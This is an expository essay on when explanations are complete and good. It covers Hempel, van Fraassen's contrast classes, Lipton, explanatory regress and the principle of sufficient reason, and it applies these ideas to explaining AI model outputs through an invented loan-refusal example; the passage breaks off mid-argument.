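# When an explanation is complete and how its quality is measured

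## What is being judged

An explanation answers the question of why something is so. Theories of explanation mostly set aside other uses of the word, such as explaining what a term means or how to bake a pie. People ask for explanations of single events (why a window broke), regularities (why gases expand when heated), each other's decisions and, increasingly over the past decade, what computer models do. Philosophers have discussed explanation since before Socrates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate begins with Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science who from the 1940s onward tried to state exactly what an explanation must contain.

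Two Latin terms come up constantly. The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, and the explanans is whatever does the explaining. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, start from a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury dips for a moment and then climbs fast. That dip and climb is the explanandum. The explanans is that heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room; once the heat gets through to the mercury, it expands too, and by much more than the glass did. (Strictly, Hempel and Oppenheim apply both words to sentences about the event, and many later writers apply them to facts. For judging explanations, little hangs on the choice.)

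A request for an explanation is not always phrased as a why-question, but it should be possible to rephrase it as one. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) gives the example "Explain the aurora borealis", which has no clear meaning until someone says which aspect is puzzling. One person may wonder why auroras normally appear only at fairly high latitudes, and another why they are brighter and more frequent when sunspots peak. Each is a separate explanandum, and an answer that explains the first may not explain the second.

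### Explaining a fact and justifying a belief

The word "why" can also ask for evidence. If a forecaster says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and a listener asks why, the listener probably wants grounds for believing the forecast. Hempel called this kind of question reason-seeking, or epistemic, and contrasted it with the explanation-seeking kind. Someone who asks for evidence does not yet accept the fact, but someone who asks for an explanation normally does and wants to know what accounts for it.

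Good evidence for a fact does not always explain it. The classic example, set out in *Preliminaries* (2023), the opening chapter of a philosophical book on explanation, is a flagpole and its shadow. One can work out the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, so the shadow is a good reason to believe that the pole has that height, but it is no part of the reason why the pole has that height. The height of the pole, however, both helps to explain the length of the shadow and is a reason to believe that the shadow has that length. Hempel thought that any adequate explanation of a fact also supplies potential grounds for believing it, but the flagpole example shows that the converse does not hold.

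Decisions add a further complication, because "explain your decision" often means "defend it". A loan officer who refused someone out of bad temper can explain the refusal truthfully without being able to justify it. The officer could also justify it afterwards with a respectable reason that played no part in the refusal. Confusing explanation with justification, in either direction, matters a good deal when a machine makes the decision.

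### Finished, and good

An explanation is complete if it answers every part of the question. Quality is a looser notion that includes at least whether the explanation is true and whether the person who asked can use it.

Suppose someone asks why Canada has summer in June and winter in December, and hears that Earth's axis tilts. This is true but incomplete, because a tilt alone would not make the seasons alternate. NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* also gives the tilt as the reason, but adds that the axis keeps pointing in the same direction as Earth travels round the Sun, so the northern half leans toward the Sun around June and away from it around December. A listener who hears only about the tilt knows that it matters but can't explain why summer ends.

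NASA's page then gives a cause for the tilt. Something big, now known as Theia, is thought to have hit the young Earth. An explanation that stopped before this would seem unfinished in a different way, since it would have answered the question about June and December but not a new question about that answer. Whether a good explanation has to address this second kind of question is much harder to settle than whether it has answered the first.

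Partial explanations are normal and often sensible. *Preliminaries* notes that people give them when the full explanation would be needlessly complex and the listener can fill in the rest, or when they don't know the rest themselves. For example, someone who hears that a lump of sugar disappeared because it went into hot tea doesn't need an explanation of solubility. Hempel and Oppenheim are stricter. If someone says a car overturned "because" a tyre blew out at high speed, they consider the explanation incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

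Many people are also satisfied by a false explanation of the seasons, that summer is hot because Earth is then closer to the Sun. NASA says, "Although this idea makes sense, it is incorrect." Earth is closest to the Sun in January, at 91.4 million miles, and farthest away in July, at 94.5 million, when the Northern Hemisphere has summer. Distance also cannot explain why the Southern Hemisphere has winter at the same time. Education does not reliably correct such ideas. *A Private Universe*, Annenberg Learner's film for teachers, includes interviews with high school students and Ivy League graduates about the causes of the seasons and the phases of the Moon, and even the brightest students in the class turn out to hold false ideas.

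Hempel and Oppenheim require the explanans, the statements that do the explaining, to be true. They would therefore not count the distance theory as a correct explanation, even though it is satisfying because it is short, rests on what everyone knows about fires and radiators, and leaves nothing obvious unexplained. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans, but rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation in one decade and stop being one in the next, when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an account was never correct, however reasonable it was to believe it.

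Truth does not guarantee an explanation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a field guide that describes a bird species accurately in every detail but does not explain how the species came to look or behave that way. *Preliminaries* describes a bad teacher who gives students a list of sentences to learn for an exam. The list includes a correct statement of why certain heavenly bodies move as they do and the law of gravitation that connects their masses and positions with their motion. The students cannot follow the mathematics, and the teacher does not help them. The teacher has told them why the bodies move as they do, perhaps even completely, but it seems wrong to say that the teacher has explained it to them. So the quality of an explanation depends at least partly on who receives it.

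### When the explanandum is an AI model

A machine-learning model computes an output from a set of input features, which are the separate pieces of information about a case, such as the words of a review, the regions of an image or the entries on an application form. The output is often a score, a number that a simple rule turns into a decision. Developers do not write the computation themselves. An automatic training process sets the model's internal numbers, of which there may be millions or far more, until the outputs fit a body of examples. The result is usually a black box: people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that whether a model is a black box depends on the observer, since the same model may be transparent to its developers and opaque to a doctor who has to act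 on its output.

An accurate model may still be unsafe to use. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a well-known case in which neural networks beat older methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often, but only because hospitals treated them faster, since they were at higher risk. A model that had learned this pattern could score well on the data and still lead hospitals to send high-risk patients home.

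Here the explanandum is the model or one of its outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) applies the old vocabulary to a program that classifies images. The classification is the explanandum, and a heatmap marking the decisive regions of the image is the explanans. (The paper reserves the word "explanation" for the procedure that produces the heatmap, though most people use it for the heatmap as well.) "Why did the model label this scan as cancer?" is a question about the model, and its answer may have little to do with the patient. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) points out that an explanation of a model can be full and valid even if the model's picture of the world is entirely wrong. Such an explanation shows readers why the output occurred without giving them any reason to believe it.

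Explanations of models differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the rating a model gave to one review, while a global explanation covers the whole model. They also differ in form. Camburu describes a model that reads "The movie was very good" and predicts four stars out of five. An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output, so it might assign 3 to "good" and 1 to "very". A rationale names only the features that mattered, here "very" and "good".

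Explanations also differ in where they come from. Many are post hoc, meaning they are attempts to account for an already trained model's behaviour from outside. LIME, a widely used post hoc method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, which serves as its own explanation.

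An inherently interpretable model may be safer, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a language-processing network weights some words more than others. Researchers had taken these weights as a direct view of the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that. Merry and colleagues argue that the type of model doesn't settle whether it is interpretable either, since people may be unable to follow a large regression formula but able to follow a sparse neural network. They also distinguish a model that is explainable, meaning that a suitable explanation of it exists, from one that somebody has explained.

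### Four words for quality

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does or computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Interpretability is how easily the intended reader can understand and use the explanation. Expressive power is what an explanation can describe in its language, which may be numerical weights, if-then rules or ordinary prose.

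The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Faithfulness is often called fidelity, plausibility is often called persuasiveness, and many authors use "interpretability" for a property of models. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups, and they also complain of inconsistent terminology. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is fairly stable, though, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) draws it in much the same way for large language models.

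The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters most, because an explanation can have either without the other. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical imaging, describes a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to separate sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background would look absurd next to the outline of a tumour, but it would be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, in which a separate component learns from human-written examples to explain the model's decisions in text. Such a text may well be convincing, but nothing in the set-up guarantees that it is faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

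### A refused loan

The following case is invented and small enough to check by eye. A lender uses a model to compute a refusal score for each application and refuses any that scores above 0.50. One applicant has three unfavourable features: low income (A), high debt (B) and a short credit history (C).

To measure the effect of a feature such as income, we have to define what removing it means, because the model still needs a value for it. A common method is to reset the feature to a reference value. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes this method in general form. Here the reference is an applicant the lender approved, so "removing" the low income means entering the approved applicant's income and leaving the rest of the form unchanged. With three features, there are eight combinations to try.

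| Unfavourable features present | Refusal score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | Approve |
| C (short credit history) | 0.30 | Approve |
| A (low income) | 0.65 | Refuse |
| B (high debt) | 0.65 | Refuse |
| A and B | 0.70 | Refuse |
| A and C | 0.85 | Refuse |
| B and C | 0.85 | Refuse |
| A, B and C | 0.90 | Refuse |

The applicant is in the bottom row. Low income and high debt are each enough for a refusal, but once one is present, the other adds little to the score. The short credit history adds 0.20 to the score whatever else is on the form, but it is not enough for a refusal by itself.

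This makes "Why did the model refuse?" harder to answer than it looks. "Because of your low income" has some merit, since a low income alone would have been enough for a refusal. But if the applicant finds a better-paid job and changes nothing else, the score only drops from 0.90 to 0.85 and the model refuses again. Paying off the debt alone has the same effect. The score falls to 0.30 only if the applicant does both. Subhash and colleagues use loan applicants as an example of readers who need a list of features they can act on, where changing those features does change the output. For such a reader, "low income" would be a bad answer, even though it is hard to fault as a statement about the model.

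## Fixing the question

"Why did the model refuse?" is hard to answer partly because it can mean more than one question. Ordinary why-questions are often ambiguous in the same way, and no one can judge an answer until the asker settles which question they mean.

The standard example is the American bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, he supposedly said, "Because that's where the money is." In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version, a priest asks because he wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than working for a living. Sutton instead explains why he robs banks rather than grocery shops. His answer is true, and it is about as good an answer to that question as there could be. But it doesn't help the priest, because honest people also know that banks have money.

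The contrast class of a why-question is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind. Often only the stress on a word indicates what they are. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) uses the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The answer "because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve untouched, but not why he ate it rather than some other fruit in the garden.

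### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to begin with why-questions. He represents each one as Q = ⟨P_k, X, R⟩. The topic, P_k, is the fact the question is about. The contrast class, X = {P_1, …, P_k, …}, is a set of propositions containing the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may want the mechanism (the heart pumps it) or the function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

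The account needs a relevance relation because the word "why" indicates little about what would answer it. Sintonen points out in *Explanation* (1989) that any speaker of the language knows that a "who" question calls for a person and a "where" question for a place. "Why" has no such category, so what counts as an answer depends heavily on what the questioner already knows.

A direct answer has the form "P_k, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it claims that the topic P_k is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A is a reason of the requested kind. Some why-questions therefore call for a correction instead of an answer. For example, if Peter and Paul both have a disease, nobody can explain why Peter rather than Paul has it.

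### Assessing an answer

Suppose Ana, who should start work at nine, arrives at 9:40 one morning, and her manager asks why she was late. The topic of the question is that Ana arrived late, and the contrast is presumably with arriving on time. The manager wants to hear about something that happened that morning, so explaining why offices open at nine would be irrelevant, even if the explanation were true. Ana says her bus broke down.

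Van Fraassen would first ask how probable this answer is, given what the manager already knows. If the bus company reports no breakdowns that day, the answer is improbable.

He would then ask how far the answer favours the topic over the contrasts. To judge this, the manager has to set aside the knowledge that Ana was late, because otherwise the probability of her being late is 1 with or without a breakdown. He admits that neither he nor other theorists can say much about how to choose which knowledge to keep. Suppose Ana is late on 5% of mornings overall, but on 80% of mornings when her bus breaks down. The answer then shifts the odds of her being late from 1:19 to 4:1. This shift matters, rather than the final probability. For example, nearly everyone who takes vitamin C recovers from a cold, but taking it doesn't explain their recovery if they would have recovered anyway.

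An answer can even favour the topic while making it less probable. Van Fraassen gives an example with 1,000 alternatives. At first, ten of them, including the topic, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 and gives each of the other 999 about 0.0009. The topic was tied with nine alternatives before the answer, and is now about 99 times as probable as any other.

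Finally, the manager can compare the breakdown with other possible answers. Say a colleague blames the rain. Buses break down more often in wet weather, and Ana is late on 10% of wet mornings, so the rain does favour her being late a little. But if the bus has broken down, the chance is 80% whether it is raining or not:

Pr(late | breakdown and rain) = Pr(late | breakdown)

Philosophers say that the breakdown "screens off" the rain. Van Fraassen's example is a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Janet's sex seems to help explain why she didn't get in, but once we know which department she applied to, it makes no difference to the probability that she was rejected.

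Van Fraassen has no formula for combining these assessments and doubts that one would be worth having. He also says he is less confident in this part of the theory than in the analysis of questions.

### When the question is answered

The analysis implies a stopping rule. If a question consists of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation, then an explanation is complete once it has answered that question, and a further "why?" is a new question with its own topic. The manager's question ends with the breakdown. Why the bus broke down is a question for the bus company's mechanic, and Ana's explanation is not incomplete because she can't answer it. Newton took much the same line about gravity. He used it to explain the tides and the motions of the planets, had no cause to offer for gravity itself, and wrote that "to us it is enough, that gravity does really exist". (Whether a series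 of such questions must come to an end is a separate problem.)

This does not let people stop wherever they like, because some follow-up questions repeat the original one. Sintonen counts an answer as conclusive only if, together with what the questioner already knows, it gives them the knowledge they were after. Suppose someone asks who authorised an arms deal and hears that it was the head of the National Security Council. If they don't know who that is, they still don't know who authorised the deal. The same seems true of why-questions. If Ana had said only that the bus "went into limp mode", and the manager had to ask what that meant, the manager's first question would still have been unanswered.

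On this view, an event also has no single complete explanation of which people's explanations are pieces. Van Fraassen thinks that even an omniscient being would not have one. It would have the information to answer any question, but information by itself is not an explanation, and if the being had no particular interests it would never ask why.

### Can anything explain anything?

The relevance relation is the weak point because, as Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon (1987) object in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, nothing in the formal definition restricts it. Someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and stipulate that the reason must concern the influence of the stars. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets that day would then be an answer, and if astrological theory implied the date, this answer would favour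 the topic as strongly as possible. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that for any two truths there is some context in which the first is the only explanation of the second.

Following Alan Richardson, Lloyd and Anderson (1993) reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that this misreads van Fraassen. He said that a factor is relevant to an explanation only if it is scientifically relevant, and that context only selects among those factors. Current science does not recognise astral influence, so he too would reject the question about Kennedy, without considering how well the planets answer it.

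This seems fair to the text, but it has a drawback. Lloyd and Anderson accept that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a scientific explanation is then any explanation that uses claims and relevance relations approved by current science. This standard doesn't help when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Kitcher and Salmon see a dilemma: either anything can count as an explanation, or theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations. Van Fraassen, who doubts that explanatory virtues are signs of truth, cannot accept the second option. Lloyd and Anderson respond that people can tell which relations are objective only by consulting the theories they accept.

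Philosophers have a similar dispute about the flagpole and its shadow. In a story van Fraassen tells, a housemaid says that the owner of a tower built it so high so that its shadow would cover a certain terrace at every sunset. Van Fraassen suggests that the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower in that context, so even the direction of an explanation can depend on context. Critics including Kitcher and Salmon answer that the owner's desire for a long shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. This seems right, since the owner had the desire before the tower cast any shadow.

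As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, any theory of explanation can accept that people's interests determine which question they ask. The controversial claim is that interests still determine whether an answer explains the topic once the question is fully specified. Someone judging an explanation can leave that dispute unsettled, because the first claim is enough to show why they need to specify the question before judging the answer.

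### Citing a difference

Answers to causal questions face a stricter test. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must normally cite a cause that was present in the first case and had no counterpart in the second. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought, but it cannot explain why India has a famine when another country with the same drought does not. India's failure to build up food reserves may explain that difference.

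Now suppose Ana's colleague Ben was on the same bus, got off when it broke down, walked the rest of the way and was at his desk by nine. The breakdown explains why Ana was late rather than on time, but it doesn't explain why she was late and Ben wasn't. The explanation for that difference is that Ana stayed on the bus after it broke down.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a weaker condition, that the explanation must cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. His example was that he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton shows that this condition accepts too many explanations. If Oxford had invited Lewis as well, Monash's invitation would still meet the condition, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford.

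Lipton leaves several problems open. It can be unclear what counts as the counterpart. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence is not the relevant one. Sometimes there is no second case to inspect, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell.

The two cases also usually differ in several ways, as the refused and approved loan applicants do. The short credit history can be excluded because it never turns an approval into a refusal, but Lipton's condition does not determine whether to cite the low income, the high debt or both.

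### Audience, language and purpose

Researchers who study AI explanations have come to a similar view. Merry and colleagues define an explanation of a model as a representation of that model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. They call a model explainable if some such representation is accurate, uses a language the audience understands and achieves the purpose. They also keep each claim separate from the evidence for it, so that one explanation can serve several audiences. For example, a patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, while a pharmacologist can check the clinical trials.

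Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) reach a similar position in *In Terms of Explainability* by combining earlier definitions. They define an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand the explanandum, in a given context and with a given goal. Their running example is a smart coffee machine, whose target groups might be consumers, maintenance workers and software developers. All three might ask why the machine made no coffee, but they would presumably need different explanations.

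The audience alone does not determine an explanation's purpose. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that people in any role may want to check a model for bias or improve it. An engineer looking for a bug may insist on faithfulness, while a layperson using the model for advice may accept a slightly less faithful explanation if it is shorter. Liao and colleagues therefore criticise studies that ask participants which explanation is "better" without specifying what it is for.

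Neither of these definitions explicitly includes a contrast class, and this looks like a real gap. An applicant who wants to know what to do next may be comparing the refusal with an approval, or with the decision on a friend's application, and the two comparisons may need different answers. So it is safer to state the contrast as well. For the invented loan model, "Why did the model refuse?" could become any of these:

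| Reader | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | What would I have to change for the model to approve my application rather than refuse it? | Both your income and your debt. Changing only one would not be enough. |
| Developer | How did the model get from these features to 0.90, rather than the 0.10 it gives the reference applicant? | Low income or high debt adds 0.55 alone, and the two together add 0.60. A short credit history adds 0.20. |
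| Auditor | Why did the model refuse this applicant but approve another with an equally short credit history, and do the lending rules allow that difference? | The other applicant had neither a low income nor high debt. Whether the lender may use those facts depends on the rules. |

The applicant could work out their answer from the developer's, but would have to do the arithmetic. The eight scores together only partly settle the auditor's question. For instance, the rules might allow a lender to consider income but not age, and low income might be much more common among young applicants. To check whether it is, the auditor would need data on many applicants, which no explanation of this one refusal would contain.

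## Whether a chain of whys must end

Ana was late because her bus broke down. That answers her manager's question, but the manager can then ask why the bus broke down, then why nobody had replaced the worn belt, and so on. Such a series, in which each explanans becomes the next explanandum, is called an explanatory regress. Aitken remarks that anyone whose child has just learned to ask "why?" finds that chains of explanation seem unending, however mundane the starting point, and that even "Because I said so" doesn't really stop them.

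A chain of whys seems to have four possible forms. It could end in a brute fact, meaning a fact that has no explanation, as opposed to one whose explanation nobody has found yet. It could end in a fact that explains itself. It could run in a circle or never end.

The philosopher of science Marc Lange (2008) went through much the same list for a student who had asked what explains the law of gravity. He ruled out a circle of explanations because each law in it would ultimately explain itself. He found the idea of an endless chain, in which every law rests on a more basic one, disappointing but knew of no argument against it. The chain might also stop at laws that could not have been different, though Lange found it hard to see why any law should be like that. Perhaps slightly different constants would turn the equations into nonsense, for instance by requiring a division by zero, but this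 still wouldn't rule out laws of a completely different form. Finally, the chain might stop at fundamental laws that could have been different and hold for no reason.

The question of whether a chain of whys must end resembles an old problem about justification. A belief needs a reason, and that reason needs a further reason, so the reasons must stop somewhere, go round in a circle or continue for ever. Ross Cameron's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Infinite Regress Arguments*, traces the problem to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Most philosophers have responded either that some beliefs don't get their justification from other beliefs (foundationalism) or that beliefs are justified together, as a system (coherentism).

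The two problems differ in at least two ways, though. If a belief rests on an unjustified reason, the belief seems unjustified too. An explanans has to be true, but it's much less clear that it needs an explanation of its own. Even if the belt had worn out for no reason, the bus would still have broken down because of the worn belt. Circular justification also seems more plausible than circular explanation. Two witnesses who tell the same story can make each other more credible, but two events can hardly cause each other, at least without time travel.

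### Does an endless chain explain anything?

Leibniz, who thought that the chain must end in God, imagined a book on the elements of geometry that had always existed, each copy made from an earlier one. We can explain the text of any copy by saying that a scribe copied it from the previous book. But we can still ask why there have always been such books, and why they contain this text. Alexandre Billon, who thinks this is the most interesting argument against endless explanations, points out that equally faithful scribes could have been copying the Bible for ever. Faithful copying explains why each book matches the one before it, but not why the series consists of geometry books rather than Bibles. Going back to an earlier copy doesn't help, because that copy is also part of the series.

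Leibniz also claimed, more radically, that a composite thing gets its existence from its parts, so if every part were itself composite, nothing would exist. The contemporary philosopher Jonathan Schaffer agrees that in such a chain existence would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved".

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the worry about endless chains with borrowed sugar. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna. If Breanna had to borrow it from Craig, then it came from Craig, who ends up a bag short. If the chain ends, however long it is, the sugar came from the last lender, who is a bag short. But if the chain never ends, everyone after Anne borrows a bag and passes it on, so Anne has gained a bag and nobody has lost one.

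The analogy may favor Leibniz too much. When sugar passes from one person to another, we know that the total amount shouldn't grow. Existence doesn't obviously work like this, since parents don't have less of it after having a child. The analogy still supports the narrower point that no transaction in the chain explains why there is any sugar in the chain at all.

In Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character called Cleanthes objects to this kind of demand, and the twentieth-century philosopher Paul Edwards is associated with the same objection. According to what philosophers now call the Hume–Edwards principle, someone who has explained each member of a series has thereby explained the whole series. (Not everyone reads Hume as going this far. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Cleanthes may only mean that each member has an explanation, even if nothing explains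 why there are any members.)

The principle that explaining each member of a group explains the whole group is plausible for many ordinary groups. Suppose five strangers are waiting at a bus stop, and we find out that one is going to the dentist, another to work, and so on. It would be odd to say that we still don't know why the five are there. But these explanations all come from outside the group. In an endless chain, the explanation of each member is always another member, and it isn't obvious that the principle still holds.

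Alexander Pruss (2013), in *Cannonball and regress*, argues that it doesn't. In his story a cannonball is at rest at noon, a cannon fires at precisely that moment, and the ball is moving at every time after noon. The argument then goes like this:

1. Why is the ball moving one minute after noon? Because it was moving half a minute after noon, and there is inertia.
2. Why was it moving half a minute after noon? Because it was moving a quarter of a minute after noon, and there is inertia. The same answer works for an eighth of a minute, a sixteenth and so on. The series never gets back to noon, so it never runs out of answers.
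3. Every member of the series now has an explanation. If the Hume–Edwards principle is true, so does the whole series.
4. But nobody has mentioned the cannon. It is absurd to think that we could completely explain the ball's motion without mentioning the cannon, so the principle is false.
5. Now suppose that there was no noon and no cannon. The chain is no more explanatory than before, since taking away the real explanation can't turn the chain into one.

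The last step matters most, because defenders of an endless past don't believe that anything like the cannon started the chain. One commenter, Hassan, objected that the story includes an explanation from the start, and that a ball that had always been moving might not need one. Pruss replied that he was asking only whether the chain explains the motion, not whether the motion needs an explanation. Saying that the ball has always been moving doesn't explain why it has.

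Another commenter, Angra Mainyu, thought that the individual explanations were inadequate, because the cannon would still be pushing the ball for a short time after noon. Pruss answered that earlier motion and inertia are enough to explain why the ball is moving at all at a given moment, even if they don't explain its exact speed. He also restated his question using elephants. Dumbo's parents explain why Dumbo exists, but they don't explain why there are any elephants, because they are elephants too. In a finite line of descent, only the link from non-elephants to the first elephant helps explain that, and an endless line of elephants has no such link.

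This seems right, and it defeats the Hume–Edwards principle in its strong form. But it doesn't prove Leibniz's claim that nothing in an endless chain could exist. Ricki Bliss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, distinguishes explaining why each member exists from explaining why anything exists at all. An endless chain can provide the first explanation for every member. It can't provide the second, but Bliss thinks it was never meant to. Whether the regress is a problem therefore depends on which explanation we wanted. And something that exists only on a certain condition still exists if the condition is met, so we have no reason to conclude that the chain would be empty.

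Graham Priest makes the same point with an endless row of objects, each either active or passive. Only the previous object can make an object active, and an active object always activates the next. So the objects are either all active or all passive, and both are logically possible. If they're all active, we can explain the state of each one by the state of its predecessor. But that doesn't explain why they are all active rather than all passive, and any explanation of that must come from elsewhere.

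### Passing a property along

Not every endless chain leaves a question like Priest's open. Following Bob Hale, Cameron distinguishes "transmissive" explanations, which pass a property along, from "non-transmissive" ones, which don't. In a transmissive case, Anne has sugar because Breanna had sugar. Breanna's having it is essential to the explanation, so Anne's sugar is only as well explained as Breanna's. For a non-transmissive case, suppose a tower is tall because its architect wanted a view of the sea, and the architect happens to be tall too. We can ask why the architect is tall and get another answer that mentions something tall. But the explanation of the tower's height never relied on the architect's height, so it isn't incomplete if we can't explain why the architect is tall.

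Peter Klein, who holds that justified beliefs require an endless supply of reasons, uses this distinction to defend his view. One proposition might be a reason for another simply because it makes the other more probable. Klein thinks the reason must also be justified, but that this isn't what makes it a reason. If so, each step can be explained on its own, and we can even say why there are any justified beliefs at all: some propositions raise the probability of others. Cameron thinks it is much harder to argue this way about existence. If A exists because B does, then B's existence is part of the explanation, and so presumably is whatever B's existence depends on.

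The complaint that an explanation "only pushes the question back" may be fair if the property that puzzled someone reappears in the explanans and the explanation depends on it. If the property is absent, or present but not needed for the explanation, the further question is a new one.

A milder objection to endless chains is that they are extravagant even if they are possible. Daniel Nolan considers the theory that the Earth rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on forever. He suggests that two turtles are worse than one, that seven million are worse still, and that an infinity of them is the limit of a series of increasing absurdities. David Lewis would have disagreed, because he thought theories should avoid needless kinds of thing but saw no harm in more things of the same kind. Cameron adds that a foundation would give all the dependent things a single, unified explanation,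 whereas an endless chain gives each of them a different one. These are reasons to doubt that the world contains endless chains, but they don't prove that it can't.

### Endless chains that explain the whole series

Leibniz, Pruss, Bliss and Priest all think that an endless chain leaves something unexplained. Billon thinks only some endless chains do. He calls a chain "complete" if nothing about it remains to be explained except the laws that connect its members.

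His simplest example replaces the faithful scribes with monomaniacs who each write out the *Elements of Geometry* whatever book they receive, and even if they receive none. The books can no longer all be Bibles. The scribes' behaviour alone explains the text of every book, and so the whole series.

This feels like a trick, since the earlier books have become irrelevant. A better example is an endless series of people who adjust the length of a plastic stick. Each person halves the difference between the stick's length and a target, say 100 cm. The stick contains a limited amount of plastic, so suppose it can't be shorter than 50 cm or longer than 150 cm.

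If the past is endless, the stick must be exactly 100 cm long now and must always have been. Suppose it were 101 cm now. Then it must have been 102 cm one adjustment ago, and before that 104, 108, 116, 132 and 164 cm, but 164 cm is impossible. A smaller error leads to the same problem further back. If the stick were now a hundredth of a millimetre too long, it would have been impossibly long sixteen adjustments ago. In general, if the stick is now off target by d, then k adjustments ago it was off by 2^k × d, which exceeds any limit for large enough k unless d is zero.

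Here the series explains the stick's length partly because it is endless. After a thousand adjustments the stick would be extremely close to 100 cm, but its exact length would still depend on its starting length. Only an infinite (or circular) series fixes the length completely.

Billon generalises this with a function f, the rule that takes each member of the chain to the one it explains. For faithful scribes f(x) = x, so any text at all can persist for ever. A chain can be complete only if f has exactly one fixed point, a value e for which f(e) = e, and if applying f repeatedly leads towards e from every starting value. The following two conditions are together sufficient:

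- f is contractive: for some k < 1, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k|x − y| for all x and y.
- The possible values are bounded.

The stick adjusters meet both conditions, with k = ½. Without a limit on the stick's length, however, the chain would not be complete, because a 101 cm stick could have a consistent history in which it was longer the further back one went.

Billon points out that scientists already use explanations of this kind. The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the roughly equal numbers of males and females by arguing that natural selection cancels out any deviation. If this is right, we can explain today's ratio without knowing what it was a thousand generations ago. Similarly, a lead ball ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever someone drops it in.

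These examples refute the general claim that an endless chain can never explain the whole series. They also offer an answer to Cameron's point about unity, since one law can explain every member without there being a first one. But they explain less than Leibniz wanted. The law about the adjusters determines how long the stick is if there is one, but doesn't explain why there is one. Billon can change the law so that the adjusters also create sticks, as he does with the monomaniacal scribes, but then the law has to explain even more, and we can ask why it holds. He suggests that laws might have endless explanations of their own. Perhaps they do, but this is a possibility rather than an example, and he doesn't claim to have shown that our universe's chain of causes is of the right type.

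### The principle of sufficient reason

Whether the chain can stop depends on whether every fact has an explanation. The principle of sufficient reason is the claim that every fact does. Leibniz made it one of the two foundations of all reasoning (the other was that contradictions are false), though he added that we usually cannot know the reasons. The principle therefore allows unknown explanations and rules out only brute facts, which have no explanation at all.

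We rely all the time on something like the principle of sufficient reason, which says that everything has an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* describes a merchant who asks one customer for a dollar a pound and another for ten. Nobody would accept that there is no reason for the difference. *The Paradox of Sufficient Reason* (Levey 2016) reports Michael Della Rocca's argument that it's hard to stop reasoning this way once we start. If "there must be some explanation" is a good argument about prices, it seems arbitrary to reject it about the universe.

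The best-known argument against the principle comes from Peter van Inwagen (1983), and Jonathan Bennett published a similar one a year later. It uses the distinction between contingent truths, which could have been false, and necessary truths, which could not. That Ana was late is contingent, and that 2 + 2 = 4 is necessary. Combining the versions in Levey and in Blado (2024), *The PSR and the Nature of Explanation*, we get:

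1. Join all the contingent truths together with "and". Call the result C.
2. C is contingent, because it would have been false if any of its parts had been false.
3. If the principle of sufficient reason is true, something explains C. Call it G. G must be true, because a falsehood can't explain anything.
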